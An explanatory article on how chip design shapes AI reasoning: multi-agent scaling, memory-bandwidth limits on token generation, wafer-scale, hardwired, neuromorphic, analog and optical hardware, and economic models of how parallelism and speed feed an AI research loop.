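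The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens the company used on this and other problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

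None of this shows how much using multiple agents helped. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent. Brown gives most of the credit to the model, saying in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive.

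Brown knows the system well, but he estimated the 10% rather than measuring it. The figure also depends on what the credit is for. A single agent might eventually have found the same proof, which Understanding AI suggests may be what Brown meant. But if that agent had needed to write about as much as the team did, it would have taken decades. In that case, the team would deserve little credit for the idea but nearly all the credit for having the proof within a week.

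### What larger teams add

Anthropic published a more controlled test of team size in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanies the model's release. The test covered teams of 1 to 100 agents on tasks lasting up to 24 hours. According to *Avalon-M1*, these are the largest fixed-size teams anyone has reported on. Larger teams scored higher, but the gains shrank as teams grew.

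Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came from going from 1 agent to 10, and that further agents added much less. When the teams had only two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time. So adding agents beyond about ten mainly produced the same result sooner. The parallelizability exponent λ measures these diminishing returns, which matter most when time is scarce, as in the race to improve AI itself.

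The results leave open whether a single agent could also catch up given enough time. In Park and colleagues' experiment, none of 64 separate agents solved the game LP85, while five agents that shared their discoveries usually did. Wang and colleagues found that doubling one agent's time on the graph task hardly helped. Both results suggest that the first few teammates help in a way that more time alone does not, at least when the agents can check their progress.

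## How today's chips make some kinds of reasoning cheap and others slow

A company can run a hundred agents at once far more easily than it can make one agent think a hundred times faster, mainly because of how chips store and move data.

### Why memory limits the speed of writing

GPUs and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) do most of their arithmetic in circuits that multiply whole matrices. The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, has a 256 × 256 grid of 65,536 multipliers. The chip loads one weight into each multiplier, then sends the input numbers across the grid, one along each row. Each multiplier multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to a running sum that moves down the column. The total at the bottom of each column is one neuron's weighted sum. At 700 million cycles per second, a full grid does about 46 trillion multiplications per second. Nvidia's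 GPUs use hundreds of smaller matrix units instead.

This works well if many inputs pass through the grid before the chip has to load new weights. Training and prompt reading supply thousands of tokens at a time, all of which use the same weights. But when a model generates text for one user, it processes only one new token per pass, so the chip fetches each weight from memory for just one multiplication and one addition.

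Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, so they fill 70 GB, and the memory delivers 8 TB per second, about as much as that of Nvidia's GB300 GPU. For one user, each token takes at least

70 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 8.75 milliseconds

which allows about 114 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes much less time. At two operations per weight, a token needs 140 billion operations, and a chip that does 4.5 quadrillion operations per second finishes them in 0.03 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

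*XQuant* (2025) describes a test for whether memory or arithmetic limits a computation's speed. The test divides the chip's operations per second by the bytes its memory delivers per second, which gives about 560 operations per byte in this example. A computation that does fewer operations for each byte it reads has to wait for memory. Writing for one user takes only 2 operations per byte. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes 2,000, because the chip uses each weight it reads for all 1,000 tokens. The chip can therefore read the prompt in about 31 milliseconds, but it needs 8.75 seconds to write 1,000 tokens.

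The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has grown. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, but their memory became only 17 times faster. At the start of 2026, no company had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models.

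Text diffusion, speculative decoding and parallel chains of thought use the idle arithmetic units because they give the chip several tokens to process each time it reads the weights. Looping doesn't have this advantage, because the chip has to read the repeated layers again for every loop unless they fit into the small memory on the chip itself.

### Serving many users at once

A chip serving many users fetches each weight once per pass and uses it for all of them. But it also has to read the stored keys and values of each user's text, which can take up as much memory as the model itself (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). The table continues the example above, assuming each user's keys and values take 1 GB.

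| Users | Data the chip reads per pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 8.9 ms | 113 | 113 |
| 10 | 80 GB | 10 ms | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 170 GB | 21.3 ms | 47 | 4,700 |
| 200 | 270 GB | 33.8 ms | 30 | 5,900 |

With 100 users, the chip produces about 42 times as many tokens per second as with one, but each user waits more than twice as long for the next token. The same calculation applies to 100 attempts at one problem or 100 agents in a team, so reasoning in parallel uses much less chip time per token than running a single attempt or agent alone.

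Companies can choose how much throughput to give up for speed, and they charge more for faster output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $50 per million output tokens at standard speed, half that for work that can wait, and twice that for Fast mode. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also offered an Ultrafast mode, which writes up to eight times as fast as standard mode. It runs on ordinary Blackwell GPUs, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). OpenAI used its own models to improve the software for it. So some of the slowness of standard services comes from software and from sharing chips among users, not from a hard limit of GPUs.

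Dividing the weights among several chips also helps, because each chip has less to read, but the chips have to exchange results in every layer. If the model has 80 layers with two exchanges each, and an exchange takes 5 microseconds, the exchanges add 0.8 milliseconds per token, however many chips there are. Eight chips reduce the time per token from 8.75 to 1.9 milliseconds, but 64 chips reduce it only to 0.9. In practice, exchanges also get slower with more chips, so beyond some point, adding chips makes the model slower. Cerebras (2026), which sells a rival design, uses this limit as an argument against GPUs, though the example shows that the first few extra chips can help a lot.

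### The hardware lottery

The strengths of available chips also influence which AI designs researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the long delay before deep neural networks succeeded. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices. Progress came after researchers began using GPUs, which engineers had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

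Applied to the transformer, the argument has three premises:

- A design can win only if researchers can train it on a lot of text with the chips they have.
- Transformers suited GPUs better than the recurrent networks of the time because they train in parallel.
- With chips better suited to serial work, recurrent networks might have done as well or better.

The transformer's early success after only a few days of training is good evidence that parallel training helped it win. But parallel training would have helped even if the transformer were the better design. The claim that it won a lottery depends on how recurrent networks would have done on other chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to test.

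A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI suggests that the transformer had advantages besides speed. They compared transformers with LSTMs, then the leading recurrent networks, at the same number of parameters. Both predicted the early words of a text about equally well, but the LSTMs stopped improving after roughly the first 100 tokens, while the transformers kept getting better with more text. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, so slow training alone doesn't explain the difference.

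In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained transformers and state-space models with 8 billion parameters on the same text. The state-space model Mamba-2 matched or beat the transformer on many tests, but it was worse at tasks that required copying details from the prompt. A hybrid that used attention in only about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Attention seems useful in itself, but the pure transformer wasn't the best design, even for GPUs.

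None of this tests the last premise directly. Mamba gets its speed on GPUs by giving up the serial depth of older recurrent networks. Networks with fully serial updates would be extremely slow to train on current chips, and researchers have done little to test them at the size of today's leading models. If a better design has lost out because it doesn't suit today's hardware, it is probably a network of this kind.

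Chips suit different model designs during training than during text generation. A recurrent network doesn't store keys and values for every earlier token, so a chip reads less from memory and can serve more users at once when texts are long. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests text diffusion as another idea that researchers may neglect because hardware favors transformers. That example is less convincing, because diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which Ma and Patterson describe as relatively easy to supply.

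Researchers and customers can also influence what chipmakers build, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out. Demand for long chains of thought has already led companies to build chips specifically for writing text quickly.

### Wafer-scale chips

The fastest new chips keep a model's weights next to the arithmetic units. Fitting all the weights there is difficult because fast on-chip memory takes up much more space per byte than a GPU's separate memory.

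Cerebras solves this by making a very large chip. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras uses most of the wafer as one chip. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory, with a total memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes (21,000 TB) per second. That is more than 2,600 times the 8 TB per second in the example above.

When a model doesn't fit on one wafer, Cerebras splits it across several, assigning a group of layers to each and sending only the results from one wafer to the next. Each token passes through the wafers in turn, so using more of them doesn't give the user a faster response. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, would need at least 12 wafers for its weights alone.

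OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second on this hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed of roughly 54. The weights and numerical precision are the same as on GPUs. Smaller models run faster. Cerebras (2026) reports that its newer system, the CS-4, runs GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens per second for one user, up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. The CS-4 uses three wafers, each with twice the memory bandwidth of the WSE-3.

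These speeds are much lower than the memory alone would allow. Two WSE-3 wafers could read the example's 70 GB of weights in 3.3 microseconds, fast enough for 300,000 tokens per second. But each token must go through every layer in order, and data takes time to travel between cores and wafers. When memory is this fast, the model's depth limits speed more.

The main limitation is memory capacity. Each user's keys and values take up the same memory as the weights. The wafer is already full, so adding more memory would leave less room for cores (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*). Cerebras plans to stack a second layer of memory on top of the wafer two generations from now.

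Wafers are also an expensive way to read prompts, a task that requires a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. Cerebras now leaves that work to GPUs. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that adding AMD's GPUs gave five times the throughput per megawatt without slowing output. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced a similar partnership that pairs its GPUs with the same Cerebras wafers.

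### Groq's chips and their place at Nvidia

Groq, a company whose technology Nvidia obtained in a $20 billion deal, spreads a model over many small chips. Each Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of on-chip memory and can read it at 150 TB per second, about seven times the memory speed of Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB. The 70 GB model would need at least 140 chips, which together could read their weights about as fast as a Cerebras wafer reads its own. Groq's software schedules each operation and transfer in advance to keep the chips from waiting for one another.

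Nvidia uses these chips alongside its GPUs. According to a summary on daily.dev, the GPUs process the prompt and run the attention stage, which needs the stored keys and values, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward stage. This keeps the keys and values for users' texts from filling the Groq chips' small memories, but data has to pass between the GPUs and Groq chips in every layer.

Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the racks were in full production. In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, they generated 3,400 tokens per second with Google's Gemma 4 31B and a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. This is impressive because long contexts usually slow generation. But Gemma is a fairly small model, and the test doesn't show how fast the racks would run a leading commercial one. Nvidia's target for agents exchanging messages is up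 to 1,500 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*.

### Models fixed in silicon

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds chips that can each run only one model. The factory builds the weights into the circuits, so the chip never has to load them. *Hardwired* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that a single transistor can store four bits of a weight and do the multiplication. A small amount of ordinary on-chip memory holds the user's text and optional adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior.

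Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Taalas measured more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user, or about 0.06 milliseconds per token. Cerebras runs the same model at about 1,900 tokens per second.

But 8 billion parameters already fill one of the largest chips that factories can normally make. At the same density, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need more than 80 chips. Taalas's figure of about 12,000 tokens per second for that model comes from a simulation, according to *Taalas HC1*. The company planned a denser second generation of chips for larger models.

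A new model also requires new chips. Taalas can make them by changing only two metal layers of the design, which takes about two months, according to Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained*. These chips may suit a company that plans to use one model for a year or more, but leading developers often replace their models sooner. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it planned to combine the technology with its GPUs (AMD, 2026).

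### What a tenfold faster chain of thought would change

Generating a chain of thought ten times faster shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't make the answer better. A user willing to wait the original time could instead let the model write a chain ten times as long, or check its work and try again. This can improve the answer, but the gains usually shrink as chains grow, and the user has to pay for the extra tokens. GPT-6 Astra also can't write more than 128,000 tokens in one response.

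Whole tasks speed up by less than the writing does. In Cerebras's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol finished professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than in standard mode, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam 6.9 times faster. If writing was always 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that it took up about 88% of the standard-mode time on the professional tasks and 92% on the exam questions. Even infinitely fast writing would then make the professional tasks only about nine times faster. The true shares may be higher, because 14 is a maximum and OpenAI hasn't published how often requests reach it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes.

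Faster writing is most valuable for inherently serial problems, where adding processors can't replace it. But it doesn't change how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes n² steps in order, a model that writes ten times faster can solve a problem only about 3.2 times as large in the same time. If the number of steps doubles whenever n increases by one, the same speedup lets n increase by only about three.

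An agent that runs experiments also has to wait for their results. OpenAI expects Ultrafast mode to let its researchers go through several rounds of some experiments in a working day instead of leaving one batch to run overnight. That is possible if the model's own reading and writing took up most of the night. If an experiment involves six hours of training another model, a faster chain of thought shortens the planning and analysis, but the training still takes six hours.

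## Brain-like, analog and optical hardware

GPUs spend so much time and energy fetching weights because, like nearly all computers, they follow a plan that John von Neumann described in 1945. A memory holds the program and the data, and a separate processor fetches what it needs, operates on it and sends back the result. In 1978 John Backus called the connection between them the von Neumann bottleneck. Reading one byte from a GPU's memory takes roughly 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers takes well under one picojoule. A model with 70 GB of weights therefore uses about 2 joules per token to fetch them when it serves a single user.

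A brain does not separate memory from processing. The strengths of its synapses store what it has learned and determine how strongly each signal affects the next neuron. Neurons are slow and fire rarely, and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts. If its 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on about two signals a second, each signal uses at most 0.1 picojoules, or 1/300 of the energy a GPU needs to fetch one byte.

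Several kinds of chip copy some of these features. They could make AI cheaper to run, but it is less clear that they would change how it thinks.

### Chips that compute when a signal arrives

Event-driven chips, also called neuromorphic chips, have many small cores, each with its own memory. A core does most of its work only when a message arrives from another core. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* explains that a GPU, by contrast, also multiplies and adds a vast number of zeros.

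Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's event-driven chip. Each weight in its matrices is −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the chip can add, subtract or skip an input instead of multiplying it. In place of attention, each layer keeps a running summary h:

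h_t = f_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) ⊙ c_t

Here c_t is new information from the current token, and f_t sets how much of the old summary to keep. Each core stores its part of the summary locally.

By a preliminary estimate, Loihi 2 generates 41.5 tokens per second for one user, using 405 millijoules per token. Two transformers with 400 and 500 million parameters, running on Nvidia's small Jetson Orin Nano, used at least 719 millijoules per token and generated at most about 15 tokens per second. But the Jetson's memory is fast enough to deliver the smaller model's weights more than 80 times a second, so better software might close much of the gap. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a larger energy saving, with a system of several Loihi 2 chips using as little as a tenth of the energy that small GPUs use.

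The model is weak, averaging 39.8% on six language tests where guessing would score about 33%. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 41.1%, and the 500-million-parameter transformer, which was trained differently, scored 51.1%. Converting the model to the chip's number format did not reduce its accuracy in a GPU simulation.

Loihi 2 also processes prompt tokens 160 times as fast as it generates new ones, because a prompt's tokens can follow one another through the layers, so many cores work at once. Keeping the weights in local memory removes the wait to fetch them, but the chip still has to generate tokens one at a time.

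SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small general-purpose processors. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) that it ran a small recurrent language model on 65 millijoules per inference, compared with 1.19 joules on Nvidia's A100 GPU, but took eight times as long. The model's units send a value only when it passes a threshold. Both chips processed one text at a time. According to *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), SpiNNaker2's processing time grows in proportion to the number of texts, while a GPU can process more texts in the same time. If the GPU's total energy use also stayed the same, it would match SpiNNaker2's energy use per text at about 18 texts.

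The energy saving also depends on the model fitting into the chip's 19.8 MB of memory. For a small layer that processes one vector, SpiNNaker2 used about a twentieth of the A100's energy. For a large layer that multiplies two matrices, it used four times as much energy as the A100 and took 700 times as long, mostly because it had to move data to and from a separate memory (the von Neumann bottleneck).

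Even the largest of these systems are far less efficient than the brain. Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons that draws up to 2,600 watts. That is about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses, although the artificial neurons can run faster.

### Digital chips with all their weights on board

IBM's NorthPole combines memory and computation but doesn't rely on sparse signals. Each chip has 256 cores and 224 MB of memory, and a model has to fit entirely into the memory of the chips that run it. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) spread an 8-billion-parameter model over 84 chips, two for each of its 40 layers and four for the output. They reduced the weights to 4 bits each and retrained the model for two weeks to recover its accuracy. It then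 averaged 56.8% on 19 tests, compared with 56.4% for the original.

The system draws 10 kilowatts and generates about 10,000 tokens per second for 28 users, or about 1 joule per token. Each token passes through the chips in turn, so with a single user most chips would be idle at any moment. If the power stayed the same, each of that user's tokens would take 28 joules.

Each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds, which is not especially fast. A GPU that reads 8 TB per second could fetch 8 GB of weights in 1 millisecond, and Taalas's hardwired chip needs only 0.06 milliseconds per token for a model of this size. But NorthPole shows that a fully digital chip can keep memory and computation together without losing accuracy, and it uses an older manufacturing process and air cooling.

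### Multiplying with electric currents

Analog in-memory chips go further and do the arithmetic in the memory itself. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a tiny device, or how easily current flows through it, and each input is a voltage. Suppose two devices on the same wire have conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, and their inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. By Ohm's law, they pass currents of 0.6 and 0.5 microamperes. These add up on the wire to 1.1 microamperes, the weighted sum 3 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1. An array of 512 × 512 devices does all 262,144 multiplications at once without moving the weights.

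*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections that analog in-memory chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an A100, for models that fit on them. But the chips' computations are imprecise. A device's conductance is never exactly the intended value, it drifts over time, and reading it adds noise. The converters that turn currents back into digital numbers are also coarse, because precise ones use too much space and energy.

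A 6-bit converter distinguishes only 64 levels, and one large output can leave most of them unused. If the outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the converter's range has to reach 8, which makes its steps wide. Karfakis and Gupta change the stored weights so that the array produces mixtures of the outputs, in this case four values of size 4. The range and the steps can then be half as large. Digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards, and the method adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

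They tested this in simulation on Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. One day after programming, the unmodified model scored 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests, barely better than guessing. With their changes it scored 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary digital version. Smaller models lost more accuracy.

Tests on physical chips have used much smaller models. Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, stored a transformer's 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million devices. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, ran a speech model with 45 million weights (Phi-4 has about 300 times as many), but did some of the computation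 off the chip.

These designs keep attention digital because it multiplies keys and values that change with every text, while the arrays suit weights that stay fixed. Digital circuits also handle the activation functions and, in the simulations, the first and last layers. The work left to digital circuits limits the energy savings, just as the serial part of a program limits its speedup under Amdahl's law. If the arrays replace work that used 95% of the energy and do it 100 times more efficiently, total energy use falls by a factor of only about 17.

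### Computing with light and noise

An optical, or photonic, chip can do the same weighted sums with light. One common component splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines the halves. All the light leaves through one exit if the waves arrive in step, and none does if they are half a wavelength out of step. A delay in between sends a chosen fraction of the light through that exit. That fraction acts as the weight, and a detector adds up the light from several beams. Beams of different colors can pass through the same circuit at once.

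In April 2025 Lightmatter reported that its optical processor, a package of six chips, had run an image classifier, a version of the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games with nearly the accuracy of ordinary digital hardware. The processor did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with a peak of about 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100 GPU, so it showed no energy advantage. Light is hard to store, so electronic memory still has to hold the weights and the text, and converting signals between light and electricity uses energy.

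Thermodynamic chips compute with the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. Heat makes a weight on a spring jiggle slightly, and if the spring is twice as stiff, the variance of the weight's position is half as large. Measuring that variance is therefore a way to divide by the stiffness. A network of coupled circuits can invert a whole matrix in a similar way, and the startup Normal Computing used eight such circuits to invert 8 × 8 matrices.

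Another startup, Extropic, designs circuits whose bits flip at random with adjustable probabilities, which suits models that generate images by removing noise. In 2025 it estimated that a chip it had not yet built could generate tiny pictures of clothing as well as a GPU does, using about 1/10,000 of the energy. Neither company's result involved a language model.

### Cheaper answers or different ones

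A digital chip that runs the same model as a GPU at the same precision gives the same answers, apart from rounding. One view is that an algorithm is the same on any hardware, just as a serial machine can imitate a parallel one, so the choice of chip affects only speed and cost. Analog noise is not a serious exception, because a program can add random numbers with similar statistics, as Karfakis and Gupta did when they simulated their arrays.

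New hardware could still change how machines reason by making other algorithms practical. Loihi 2 suits networks that carry a state from one step to the next, including fully serial ones that would be slow to train on GPUs. But the model that Abreu and colleagues ran on it isn't fully serial. Its f_t and c_t don't depend on the layer's previous summary, so a computer can merge its updates in pairs, as it can with Mamba's. The small network on SpiNNaker2 does feed its own outputs back into its updates, so it is a better example of a design that is slow to train on GPUs.

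In *On The Next Generation For Neuromorphic Computing and Neuromorphic AI*, Grindrod expects larger differences. He argues that machines closer to the brain might develop individual expertise, blind spots and illusions, and might answer inconsistently depending on their current state. One reason he gives is that a neuron's response depends on timing. It fires once if two signals arrive at the same instant, but can fire twice if they arrive far enough apart. In his simulations, giving all connections the same delay sharply reduced the variety of firing patterns, and he criticizes chips such as Loihi for updating in fixed time steps.

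This is a good reason to study networks with varied delays, but Grindrod's simulations ran on conventional computers, so they don't show that such networks need special hardware. His link between firing patterns and human traits such as illusions is much more speculative than the result about delays.

### Mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed "mortal computation", in which each device learns to use its own components, including their quirks and defects. Digital chips use a lot of energy to make every transistor behave reliably, so that any copy of a chip can run the same program. A model's weights can therefore still be used after the machine that learned them fails. If devices didn't need to behave identically, engineers could build them from cheap, imprecise analog parts that need very little power. But one device's weights would be useless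 in another, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

Such a machine would need a new way to learn. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the result. This requires an accurate description of what each layer computed, which nobody would have for a device full of unknown quirks. Hinton's alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm, runs the network once on real data and once on false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. In his tests, which were far less demanding than training a language model, this did about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits but somewhat worse on small color photographs.

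Mortal machines would also be bad at sharing what they learn. One could teach another only by giving it answers to imitate. Thousands of identical digital copies can each read different text and then combine their weight changes, sharing billions of numbers at a time, far more information than written answers can convey. Hinton later came to think this advantage might make digital intelligence superior to biological intelligence, despite its energy use.

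Today's analog chips are not mortal in Hinton's sense, because engineers keep a digital master copy of the weights and program it into each chip. They treat the chip's quirks as errors to overcome. Because noise differs from chip to chip, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, trained language models with random noise added to the weights, so that the same model would tolerate the noise of many chips. Two chips programmed from one file still won't behave exactly alike, but neither holds knowledge that the other lacks. This approach keeps models easy to copy, but it requires converters, calibration and other measures that a machine trained on its own quirks might not need.

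### Enbrainment

Two machines might give identical answers and still differ in whether they have a mind. *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) introduces the term "enbrainment" for the degree to which particular pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of an algorithm, keep those roles over time, and serve only one system. Human brains are fairly enbrained because the visual cortex, for example, processes vision for one person throughout life. A GPU, by contrast, uses the same circuits for every layer and for many users, and different machines may produce different parts of one answer.

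Shiller gives three reasons why this might matter, though he doesn't claim that any of them settles the question:

- **What counts as running an algorithm.** If any matching between physical states and steps of an algorithm is enough, John Searle argued, even the molecules in a wall run a word processor. Requiring a separate physical part for each part of the algorithm would rule this out.
- **What fills a mental role.** Functionalists define mental states by what they do. Some may hold that a role must belong to something that exists independently of it, such as a circuit, rather than to data that moves around in memory.
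- **What makes someone the same individual over time.** Some philosophers think a person survives only if the physical basis of their basic mental capacities survives. A model that runs on different chips from one moment to the next has no such lasting basis.

The first reason supports enbrainment least, because Shiller accepts that other restrictions might also exclude the wall. The third supports it only for people who already think personal identity depends on physical continuity. None of the three implies that an enbrained machine would reason better or reach different conclusions.

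Shiller expects enbrained AI mainly in robots, which need quick reactions and low power use, and expects data centers to keep sharing flexible hardware among many users. NorthPole has features of both. Each chip keeps the same part of one model for as long as that model is loaded, which meets the first condition, but it does that part's work for 28 users at once.

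## What parallelism and speed contribute to the growth of AI capability

An AI company with more or better chips can run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or run a better model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme form of each. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

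To some extent, one kind of superintelligence can replace another. As with processors, one copy that runs ten times faster can replace ten ordinary copies, but the reverse isn't always true. Speed and numbers might not make up for a lack of ability. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Bostrom thought that any of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two.

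In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would start an "intelligence explosion". He expected the machine to contain a vast number of artificial neurons and to need "ultraparallel working". He suggested giving many of the neurons tiny short-range radios to avoid wiring them all together. Good's explosion depends on each machine being a better designer than the last, whereas most recent models of an intelligence explosion depend on having more copies of the machine.

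### How much each added agent is worth

Economists use an exponent, λ, called the "stepping on toes" parameter, to measure the value of extra workers. N workers at once produce as much as N^λ workers would with no losses. When λ = 1, nothing is lost, and a lower λ means that workers duplicate work or get in one another's way.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated λ for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents by comparing the tokens that a team and a single agent needed for the same performance. In his main example, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent. Each therefore wrote about half as many as the single agent, and the team could in theory finish in half the time. This makes the four agents equivalent to two working without losses, so 4^λ = 2 and λ is 0.5. Ord's overall estimate is 0.5 to 0.7. Understanding AI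 reports that this is close to economists' estimates for human teams.

| Agents working at once | Worth without losses if λ = 0.5 | Worth without losses if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 |

If these figures applied to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would have done as much as one agent working for one to six years, rather than the 100 years their hours add up to. This is a large extrapolation, to a different model and a far larger team. In Anthropic's test of team size, agents beyond the tenth added much less than the first ten, so λ may well fall as teams grow.

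Running one agent ten times faster has no such penalty, as long as the agent isn't waiting for something else. Matching it would take about 27 agents at normal speed if λ is 0.7, and 100 if λ is 0.5.

When λ is low, a company also loses less output by trading copies for faster or smarter agents. Suppose it switches to agents that each need ten times as much computation. It can run only a tenth as many, but the smaller number reduces output by a factor of 3 to 5 rather than 10. The switch increases total output if each new agent is more than five times as productive, whether through speed or intelligence.

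The estimate may be too low for very long tasks. Ord points out that such curves usually stop before a single agent fills its context, which is 1 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that point the agent has to summarize its own work and loses detail, so a team might catch up. But he adds that ten agents with 900,000 tokens each can't read one another's full reasoning, so they have to exchange summaries too.

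### The accelerating research loop

Suppose AI agents do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. If they find a way to run the same model with half the computation, the chips can run twice as many researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out. Economists often write the balance between these two effects as

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

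where A is the efficiency of the software, R is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When the researchers are themselves software on fixed chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up without limit if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

The models assume different values of λ. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) compares two of them. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling "effective research labor" makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. But effective labor can also grow because researchers get better or faster, so this figure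 may not be directly comparable with Ord's.

The next table shows how much the assumption matters if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and each later doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the one before.

| Progress per month with twice as many researchers | Time for the second doubling | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times as fast (Chan and colleagues) | 6.9 months | 1.3 months |
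| 2 times as fast (Davidson and Eth) | 9 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.62 times as fast (λ = 0.7) | 11.1 months | 8.7 months |
| 1.41 times as fast (λ = 0.5) | 12.7 months | 15.2 months |

With these numbers, Ord's range includes both a loop that speeds up and one that slows down. But the factor of 1.5 is invented, and researchers can only infer the real one from history. Suppose human research teams doubled in size every year and had a λ of 0.6, so they did about 1.5 times as much work each year as the year before. If software efficiency doubled once a year over the same period, each doubling must have been about 1.5 times as hard as the last.

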